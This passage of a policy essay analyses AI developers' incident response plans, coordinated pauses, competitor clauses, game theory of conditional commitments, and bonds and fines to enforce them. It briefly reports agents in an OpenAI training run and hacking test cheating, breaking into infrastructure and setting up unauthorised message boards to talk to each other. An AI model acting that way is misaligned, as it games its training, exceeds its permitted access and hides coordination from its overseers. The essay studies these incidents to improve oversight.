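The Hugging Face incident strengthens the objection about incentives. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. A limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

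Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game a perplexity limit. For example, a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe). They would support the limit, preferably as one part of a broader set of measures.

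Companies' scores are also difficult to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first scores 0.70, while the second scores 0.56 and appears much closer to danger. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but the companies would also need to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which it can hardly give to its rivals. A neutral body could keep a secret text and run the test itself.

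An outside body could also spare developers from publishing their scores. Confidentiality is an obstacle to publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. An evaluator checking a common limit would need to publish even less, because other filers only need to know whether a developer has crossed it.

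With these repairs, perplexity would be a reasonable trigger for restraint when combined with measures of what models learn after pretraining. It would still be a poor trigger for a plan about escaped agents. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. Those additions do not change a model's pretraining loss.

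Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other measures: the share of a company's AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The oversight measure could be especially useful in a response plan. For example, a developer might write, "We will not start a test in which agents can use tools unless our monitors cover it." That rule would have applied to OpenAI's hacking test before any agent had misbehaved.

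### How much to standardise, and how much to leave to judgement

Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Every developer would then test for the same capabilities, and outsiders could compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could start the list before the standards bodies are ready.

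Response plans need common definitions for the same reason. If one filer says that an agent has "entered" a system when it logs in, and another only when it changes something there, their plans will take effect at different times. But a fixed list of incident types would be a mistake. OpenAI concluded from its own experience that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident. Staff who had to choose from a list might have filed the June alert under ordinary network trouble.

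A sensible compromise is to standardise the parts that filers have to compare, such as the scenario, the definitions, the start of each deadline, the contacts and the expiry date. Filers could describe their actions and resources in their own words, because a cloud provider that has to cut off a customer needs quite different instructions from a hospital that has to work without its AI system.

How precise the actions should be is harder to settle. Companies resist fixed triggers partly because these limit what managers can decide in the moment. That objection is fair, since nobody can foresee every crisis. But OpenAI's on-call staff used their judgement on 27 June and let the test continue.

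The costs of error favour a strict rule for stopping tests. If stopping a test costs $50,000 and failing to stop a real intrusion costs $10 million on average, stopping is cheaper whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5 per cent (50,000 divided by 10 million). The rule would therefore break even if 199 of every 200 stops were needless. Staff might lose patience with it long before needless stops became that common, so it helps to give them a short time to show that an alert is false. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule does this, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the test.

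A strict rule should describe what the agents achieve, not how they do it. If OpenAI had written a rule in early July against the agents' first message board, it might not have covered the second, which worked differently. A rule against any unauthorised communication between agents would have covered both.

A plan needs more flexibility once customers depend on the model. Cutting off a hospital's AI system without warning could hurt patients, so the person in charge may need to limit the model gradually or keep it running for some users. The plan can allow this and still be checkable if it lists the permitted departures and who may approve them. It should leave the person in charge free to act sooner or more cautiously than promised. Anyone who decides to do less than promised should have to record the reason and tell the other filers at once, because a cloud provider waiting for a shutdown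 request needs to know it won't come.

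## Can a plan depend on what rival developers do?

A developer can stop its own hacking test whatever its rivals are doing, but pausing a training run for months is harder to promise because much of the benefit depends on whether the rivals pause too. Developers have therefore begun to write their rivals' behaviour into the "if" part of their commitments.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause and "would change who the front-runner is". They think a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. If the means of verification existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow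 down or pause alongside others who verifiably did the same.

That is close to an if-then commitment, but it names no rivals and sets no date, and the word "expects" leaves Anthropic free to decide otherwise. Favaro and Clark themselves point out that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Employees of several companies who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement gave the same reason for not stopping alone, citing "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

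In September, Amodei divided his proposals by whose cooperation they needed. Anthropic would admit the outside evaluators it had promised, known as embedded evaluators, whatever anyone else did. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries and some help from governments. A third step would also need the cooperation of authoritarian governments. The division makes sense because a company gives up little of its lead by letting evaluators in, and the evaluators could later tell rivals whether it had paused.

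Anthropic has since done more on its own. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) also reported a delay in training in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported that the company's pace of development was twice the previous year's, so it is too early to say how much Anthropic has slowed down.

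### When each plan waits for the other

Suppose developer A files a plan that reads "We will restrain if B does, and otherwise continue", and developer B files the same plan about A. Both keep their word if both restrain, but also if both continue, because then neither condition is met. A promise is broken only if one restrains and the other doesn't. Someone who reads both plans therefore learns that A and B will do the same thing, but not whether they will restrain or continue.

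In practice, both developers would probably keep training models, because both are training when the plans take effect and each waits to see the other stop. If both had already paused, the same plans would have kept them paused.

One way out is to choose a trigger that does not depend on anybody going first. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, includes a version in which a single auditor evaluates the models of several developers, and all of them pause if any model fails. (Antitrust law may restrict such agreements.) Another way is to make each promise depend on what rivals have filed, which everyone can check before anyone has to act. An invented clause might read:

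> If at least four of the five listed developers have filed this clause by 1 March, every filer will stop training models above the agreed size on 15 March. The pause will last 90 days unless the evaluators report that fewer than four developers have stopped. If fewer than four have filed by 1 March, no filer has to stop.

On 2 March every filer can count the filings. If there are four or more, a filer that trains on 15 March has broken its promise even if all the others train too, so the plans no longer allow everyone to keep training. After that date, a filer that has heard nothing about its rivals keeps its training runs stopped by default. If the default were instead for everyone to restart unless the evaluators confirmed the pause, one late report would end the pause.

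The minimum number protects a developer from pausing with too few others, but it is hard to know how high to set it. Suppose each of the five developers gets 7 if there is no deal and 9 if all of them restrain themselves. If only four do, those four get 8 each and the fifth gets 10. If the clause requires all five, a developer whose rivals keep their word can't lose by filing, because it gets 9 if everyone files and 7 otherwise, while staying out guarantees 7. But any one developer can then block the deal. Requiring only four prevents this, but a developer that expects the other four to file then gets 10 by staying out instead of 9 by filing. All five may therefore delay, each waiting for the others to file.

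### A compact between states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which American states have been joining since 2007, is an existing agreement of this kind. Each member promises to award its presidential electors to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, whoever wins the state. A state that did this alone could give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, with little prospect of changing how the country elects presidents. The promise therefore takes effect only when the members together hold a majority of the electoral votes, at least 270 of 538, and until then they award their electors as before.

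Members must enact the compact "in substantially the same form", so no one has to work out whether two different promises are compatible. The compact also limits withdrawal. A state that withdraws in the last six months of a president's term stays bound for that election, so it cannot wait to see who is ahead in the autumn and then leave. A pause clause would need a similar rule, because a developer would be most tempted to withdraw just after its rivals had stopped.

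Once members hold 270 electoral votes, they decide the election however the other states vote. AI developers may be unable to set an equivalent threshold. If a single developer outside a pause could cause a catastrophe by itself, only a pause that includes every developer would give the filers the same assurance. A pause by four out of five developers might still lower the risk enough to be worthwhile, but each developer would have to judge that for itself.

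The compact had still not taken effect by 2024, seventeen years after the first state joined. Its members held 209 votes by then. All the member states had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020, so the other votes it needed had to come from states that saw less reason to join. A pause clause might gain signatories in the same way, starting with the developers that wanted to pause anyway.

### What game theory promises

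Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that conditional promises can solve even the prisoner's dilemma if the players make them as computer programs that read each other before choosing. Suppose A submits a program that chooses restraint if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise continues. If B submits the same program, both restrain themselves and get 9. If B submits anything else, A's program continues, and B gets at most 7. B therefore has no reason to switch, and by symmetry neither does A.

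Tennenholtz's program avoids the circle because it checks the text of the rival's program rather than predicting what the rival will do. But it is brittle, since one stray comma in B's program makes A continue. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). This program restrains unconditionally with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the rival's program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Eventually the 1 per cent chance makes one simulated program restrain, and the programs simulating it copy that choice in turn. The small chance of restraining unconditionally serves the same purpose as the default in the invented clause.

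In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved that, in any two-player game, suitable commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Each player can adopt a commitment that depends on the other's commitment, or play without one. In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, each can guarantee itself 7 by continuing. Mutual restraint, which gives each 9, therefore qualifies, but so does mutual continuing. An unequal deal in which A always restrains and B continues a fifth of the time also qualifies, giving A 7.2 and B 9.2 on average. The theorem shows that restraint is possible but does not determine which deal the developers will commit to, and B will presumably push for the unequal one.

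The theorems of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues assume that players can read each other's commitments and cannot depart from them afterwards. Companies' frameworks are far from meeting these conditions. Rivals can read a published framework but can't know how executives will interpret it, and Zhu found that developers have often rewritten their frameworks without announcing what they changed. The theorems therefore describe the most that response plans could achieve. How close developers get depends on how precisely they write their plans and how firmly they are bound to follow them.

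### What developers have promised about their rivals

Developers' existing competitor clauses are much looser than a program. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of them. OpenAI included one in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and Google DeepMind included one in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised.

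| Developer | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the lead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic, among careful rivals | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | It will "meet or exceed" their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
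| Anthropic, behind on one safeguard | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival |
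| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |

Anthropic's clauses mostly strengthen its safeguards, but they leave a large gap. Suppose it has four competitors at the frontier, three careful and one careless. The first clause does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead. The second does not apply either, because it requires strong evidence about *all* competitors, including the careless one. In effect, the minimum number of participants is all of them, so any single rival can release Anthropic from its promise to delay. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses do not cover, but this only describes its attitude, and nobody could hold it to that.

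Outsiders would also struggle to tell when the clauses apply. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model follows its threshold for automated research, which is met by AI that could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet this threshold, though the company was unsure. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a filing to investors the next day that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models.

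Half of the condition in the leading-developer clause may therefore be met. Whether the clause commits Anthropic to a delay depends on the other half, its private evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether one of its scenarios applies, and will have to use its best judgement.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses let a developer do less because a rival is doing less. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy similarly allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha agrees that this is the kind of transparent, conditional mechanism the field needs, but objects that it relaxes a commitment and does nothing to limit the harm once the careless developer has gone ahead.

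### The case for lowering safeguards

Developers defend these clauses mainly on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine he doubted that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

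Some critics think that making a plan depend on rivals changes the original commitment. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that an early description of if-then commitments included a promise to delay development "if needed", and found it odd to read that as allowing an exception when rivals do not delay. The commenter conceded that the same text discussed "escape clauses" and relied mainly on government policy. Both readings have some support, which is a good reason to write the exception down.

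OpenAI's clause rests on a narrower argument about marginal risk. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, guarding an equally capable one achieves little, because they need only one source. This argument is largely right for misuse, provided the rival's model really is as capable and as easy to obtain.

The argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival is careless fails for loss of control over AI. Suppose each of two developers has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of a model, independently of the other, and good safeguards would cut this to 0.5 per cent. If one developer adopts the safeguards, the chance that at least one of them loses control falls by 1.47 percentage points if the rival lacks safeguards and by 1.49 points if the rival has them. The safeguards reduce the risk by almost the same amount in both cases because a runaway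 model at one company does not make the other company's model any safer. A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards should therefore cover only those against misuse, unless the developer can show that stopping development would make its rivals more careless.

### How one mistake could spread

Even a justified exception can go wrong if it relies on false information. Suppose three developers all keep their safeguards at level 10 on an agreed scale, and each has filed a clause allowing it to match its laxest rival.

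| Day | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A newspaper wrongly reports that C has dropped to level 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tuesday | A believes the report and matches it | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Wednesday | B sees that A really is at 4, and matches it | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Thursday | C sees A and B at 4, and matches them | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Friday | The newspaper publishes a correction | 4 | 4 | 4 |

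By Friday the original report has become true. Each developer can justify its level by pointing to the other two, none has broken its plan, and the correction gives none of them a reason to return to 10.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would help a lot here. If every developer had to stay at least one level above its laxest rival, A could have dropped only to 5. After the correction, the laxest developer would have to climb above the others, then the next laxest would, until all three were back at 10. But real safeguards have no numbered levels, so two companies could each sincerely believe that its own were stricter.

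Such mistakes are likely, because even people with good access disagree about what is happening inside a developer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said its AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of 2 that would meet its threshold. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. A rival relying on press reports would have had far less information.

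A safer clause would forbid any developer to relax its safeguards until a neutral evaluator had checked the report and the accused developer had had a week to answer it. It would also restore the earlier safeguards automatically if the report turned out to be wrong. Waiting a week does little harm when a report is true, because the careless rival's model is already out.

### Committing first

A developer can also use a commitment to force its rivals to give way. Suppose that two developers face a danger that becomes a catastrophe only if both continue, and that each would prefer the other to do the restraining:

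| | Rival restrains | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 8 | 4 |
| Developer continues | 10 | 0 |

If A irrevocably commits to continuing and B finds out in time, B should restrain, because B gets 4 by restraining and 0 by continuing. A then gets 10, so both want to commit first. If both commit to continuing before either has read the other's announcement, both get 0.

Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Agents who see the advantage of committing early may bind themselves before they have thought carefully or learned what others have done, sometimes with disastrous results. Kokotajlo was concerned mainly with advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves very quickly and firmly. Companies find it harder to make a promise irrevocable, so the race between them should be less intense.

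A registry could strengthen the incentive to commit first. A plan that reads "We will keep training unless every competitor stops first" is a threat, and any penalty for breaking plans would make it as credible as a promise of restraint. The registry could remove the advantage of speed by publishing all filings on the same day and letting everyone revise them for a month before they become binding. It could also enforce only promises of restraint. A developer that announced it would continue regardless could then change its mind without penalty, so its rivals would have less reason to give way.

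### Developers that never file

Some developers will stay out however well the registry is designed, and the most important of them may be abroad. Goldstein (2026) thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and notes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that Anthropic's discussion of one never uses the word "China". A Fudan University analysis of the same proposal concludes that it could work only if both the United States and China took part.

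China's domestic rules may be less of an obstacle than its rivalry with the United States. China already requires AI models to be registered and tested (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), so developers there are used to filing with a regulator. The two governments have also agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls on China, and he rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

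Checking a foreign developer's promise would be difficult. Anthropic believes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued training could take the lead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, however, argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make unapproved runs extremely hard to hide. But inspectors can work only where a government admits them, so they would not help with countries that refuse to join.

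The filers may not need every developer to take part at first. *America First*, an essay on pacing AI, discusses whether the United States could slow down alone, given that no other country can currently produce a frontier model. If that is right, American developers could pause until their lead ran out. If they were nine months ahead of the nearest outsider and wanted to keep a three-month lead, they could pause for six months, provided the outsider kept to its usual speed and did not learn from their published work.

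Their plan would need a clause to end the pause early if the outsider caught up faster than expected, and somebody would have to estimate the gap. The outsider would have reason to hide its progress so that the others stayed paused, while any filer tired of waiting would have reason to exaggerate that progress. Before the pause begins, a plan should therefore name the body that will make the estimate, and it should not leave the decision to the developer that most wants to restart.

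## What would make breaking a plan costly?

A developer that has grown tired of a pause will still keep its word if it would lose more than it gains by breaking it. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows how people can arrange this for themselves. In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. Refusing to pay more achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer could. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now gain him less than $4,000 on the house and lose him $5,000 on the bet. His refusal is therefore sincere, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

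Schelling's buyer uses the bet to pressure the seller, whereas a developer would use one to reassure its rivals. Both bets work by making one of the bettor's own options worse in a way that others can see.

### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make others believe it. It can sink a cost, for example by mobilising troops, which takes money whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it backs down, for example by making a threat so publicly that voters would punish its leader for retreating. A sunk cost can show that a developer is serious, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to break a promise, because a developer that spent $1 billion to prove its sincerity would gain as much from cheating as if it had spent nothing.

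Most of the devices that could support a response plan tie the developer's hands:

| Device | Type | What a developer loses by breaking its plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity bought in advance, such as a response team on standby | Sunk cost | Nothing more, since the money has gone | The temptation to break the plan remains |
| Forfeitable bond | Tied hands | The bond | Whoever holds it may give it back |
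| Insurance | Tied hands | Its cover, or a low premium | The insurer may end up paying for the breach |
| Eligibility for government contracts | Tied hands | The contracts | Governments also withdraw contracts for other reasons |
| Access to public computing | Tied hands | Computing time | Worth little to a company with plenty of its own |
| Lighter regulation for good plans | Tied hands | The exemptions | Worth little where the rules are already light |
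| Legal liability | Tied hands | Fines or damages | Slow, and vague wording can escape it |
| Reputation | Tied hands | Staff, customers or investors | Outsiders must learn of both the promise and the breach |

Mengesha proposes several of these devices but does not say how large any should be. Mengesha also suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. That is plausible for a cloud provider that loses little by following its plan, but much less plausible for a developer that would profit from breaking one.

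A developer that has already paid for spare capacity, such as a response team, can follow its plan more cheaply. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls this a reducible cost, which the sender pays at the start and recovers in part or in full by doing what it said. A cash bond fits this description even better. Quek also describes instalment costs, such as the response team's wages, which fall due over time whatever the sender does.

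Quek tested all four types of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read about a country that threatened war over a disputed territory, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The cost of the threat to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale.

| Type of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
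| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the country could get its money back. The rows can be compared only roughly. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in all four, but the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The participants were also judging an imaginary war, which is very different from a company's promise to pause. Even so, the results give a regulator some reason to prefer a deposit to a fine of the same size, and to expect very little from a token fine.

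### Rewards that a government can take away

Losing a reward can deter a developer as a penalty would, provided that the developer values the reward and expects to keep it by behaving well. The largest companies don't value public computing enough for its loss to deter them. Anthropic alone has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's initial public offering.

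Government contracts may not meet the second condition. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the litigation since. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

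Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic lost government business by insisting on limits. It also warned investors that its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Developers would have more reason to value contracts or lighter rules if an independent panel awarded them according to a published score.

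Breaking a plan can damage a developer's reputation without any government acting, but the effects are hard to predict. Before Anthropic's listing, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that Anthropic's head of alignment science backed his comments. The company still raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It might have raised more without the accusation, but investors were not put off. They may even welcome a broken promise if keeping it would have meant giving up revenue.

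### How large the penalty must be

In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint pays each 9, joint continuing pays each 7, and continuing alone pays 10 and leaves the rival with 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains. A developer expects 9*p* from restraint and 10*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 3*p* from continuing. Now suppose that continuing breaks its plan and carries a penalty *F*, which the developer has to pay with probability *q*. Continuing is then worth 7 + 3*p* − *qF*, so restraint is at least as good when

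*qF* ≥ 7 − 6*p*.

If the rival is 90 per cent likely to restrain and half of all breaches are detected and punished, *F* must be at least 3.2. The less a developer trusts its rival, the larger the penalty it needs:

| Chance that the rival restrains | Smallest sufficient penalty when *q* is one half |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 0% | 14 |

A penalty between 2 and 14 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the developers would still need common knowledge of both the plans and the penalties. A penalty above 14 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. But it would also hold a developer to restraint when its rival continued, leaving that developer with nothing, so few developers would agree to it.

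If a plan excuses a developer whose rival continues, the developer is less likely to face the penalty, so the penalty needed at 90 per cent trust rises from 3.2 to about 3.6. If spare capacity under the plan reduces the loss from restraint by 1, the penalty needed falls from 3.2 to 1.2.

For illustration, if breaking a plan would gain a developer $2 billion and half of breaches are detected, the bond must exceed $4 billion. A gain of $2 billion is not absurd for a frontier developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or about $1.8 billion of operating profit. A pause in training would not stop sales straight away, so the gain from breaking a pause might be smaller. It could also be far larger if it decided which company led the industry.

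Existing fines are far smaller than this. California's maximum of $1 million for breaking a framework is 4,000 times too small, and with a 50 per cent chance of detection it would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations is also far too small. The European Union can fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the AI Act. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if its third-quarter revenue held for a year, or half the bond in the example.

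Better detection would allow a smaller bond. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of breaches, the bond would need to exceed only $2.2 billion. But inspectors are no use without a penalty. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes a duty to fix whatever the testers find.

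### Liability for false statements

The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. A developer might well break this rule if it told hospitals it could halt a runaway agent within 30 minutes but had no means of doing so.

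In summer 2026, the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. News of the probe broke on 30 September, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. With the incident records and marketing materials, investigators could compare what happened with what the companies told customers. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

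The FTC's power would cover only some response plans. A promise to pause training probably affects few customers' decisions to buy, and a confidential filing never reaches customers. The agency also generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. Those penalties can be large enough to matter. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order. But that penalty came seven years after the order, which is slow when a new model may appear every few months.

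Listed companies such as Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta also face securities law, under which investors can sue if a material false statement costs them money. But a developer that secretly skips a promised pause may make its shareholders richer, at least until something goes wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

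Another difficulty is that a plan describes the future, so a developer can break a sincere promise without having lied. American law also largely protects listed companies' forward-looking statements if they carry adequate warnings, except those made in an initial public offering. Liability works better for statements about the past, so a registry could require each chief executive to sign an annual list of every trigger the company had met and what it did in response. Omitting a trigger would make the list a false statement of fact.

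Liability also affects what companies are willing to say. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the commentary site The State of AI predicted that candour about risk was "about to acquire a price". Anthropic nevertheless warned investors at length, including about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This makes sense because a warning protects a company against the later charge that it hid a danger, whereas a promise gives a plaintiff something to compare with the company's conduct. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", so a company worried about lawsuits has reason to warn more, promise less and keep its promises vague.

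Anthropic's prospectus fits this pattern, since Mowshowitz reads it as not committing the company to slow down unilaterally. But Amodei had taken much the same position in September, so fear of lawsuits may not have influenced the prospectus.

### What happened to mining companies' bonds

Mining companies have posted forfeitable bonds for decades. Under a 1977 federal law, an American coal company must post a bond before it digs, large enough to pay for restoring the land if the company fails to do so itself. It gets the bond back as it completes the restoration.

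The bonds have often been too small. When the operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, the state held a bond of about $5 million, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. The US Government Accountability Office's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) covers 48 mining operations on federal land whose operators had stopped work without restoring the land. The financial guarantees were inadequate for 25 of them. Some operators had never posted the required guarantee or had posted too little, and some guarantors had gone bankrupt.

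Some states also let large coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay without setting money aside. Alpha Natural Resources had self-bonds of about $411 million in Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015. The state settled for a priority claim to $61 million.

AI developers should post cash or a guarantee from a separate, solvent company, because a bond in a developer's own shares would lose value after a disaster, when the regulator would most need to collect it. The amount also needs frequent revision. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 per cent in one quarter, and if the gain from breaking a plan grew as fast, a $4 billion bond would have to double within six months.

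Bonds seem to change behaviour when regulators enforce them. Texas tightened its bond requirements for oil and gas producers in the early 2000s, and Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that environmental outcomes improved sharply. But an abandoned pit or well is easy to see, while a developer could train a model in secret, so an AI developer's bond has to be large enough to make up for breaches that nobody detects.

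### Whether anyone would collect

Regulators may be reluctant to seize the bond. Suppose a developer breaks its pause, and a week later the regulator needs the company's engineers to contain a runaway model. Seizing $4 billion from the company would then be awkward, and the developer can foresee this when it decides whether to break the pause. If the regulator lets off half of the offenders it catches, the chance of losing the bond falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the bond has to rise from $4 billion to $8 billion to deter developers equally well.

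Schelling noticed the same weakness in his own example, since the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. He suggested that the buyer bet with many people, so that the seller would have to find and persuade them all. He also imagined institutions whose business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

A registry could adapt the first idea by giving the forfeited money to the filers that had followed their plans. If four rivals each had a right to $1 billion, the regulator could not waive the penalty without the consent of all four. The rivals would then have a motive to make false accusations, so an independent body would have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

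### Vague plans and small companies

Penalties can also encourage developers to file vague or modest plans. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of missing a 30-minute deadline, a miss has a 50 per cent chance of being detected, and a detected miss forfeits a $4 billion bond. Committing to the deadline has an expected cost of $200 million, while writing "promptly" instead costs nothing.

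Mining law avoids part of this problem because the government sets the restoration standard, so a company can't shrink its bond by promising to restore less. A registry could likewise set the bond for each scenario and require a number in every deadline field. If a filer left the number out, the registry could hold it to the shortest deadline any similar filer had chosen. Penalties should also rise with the seriousness of the breach, since no sensible company would agree to risk losing $4 billion over a ten-minute delay.

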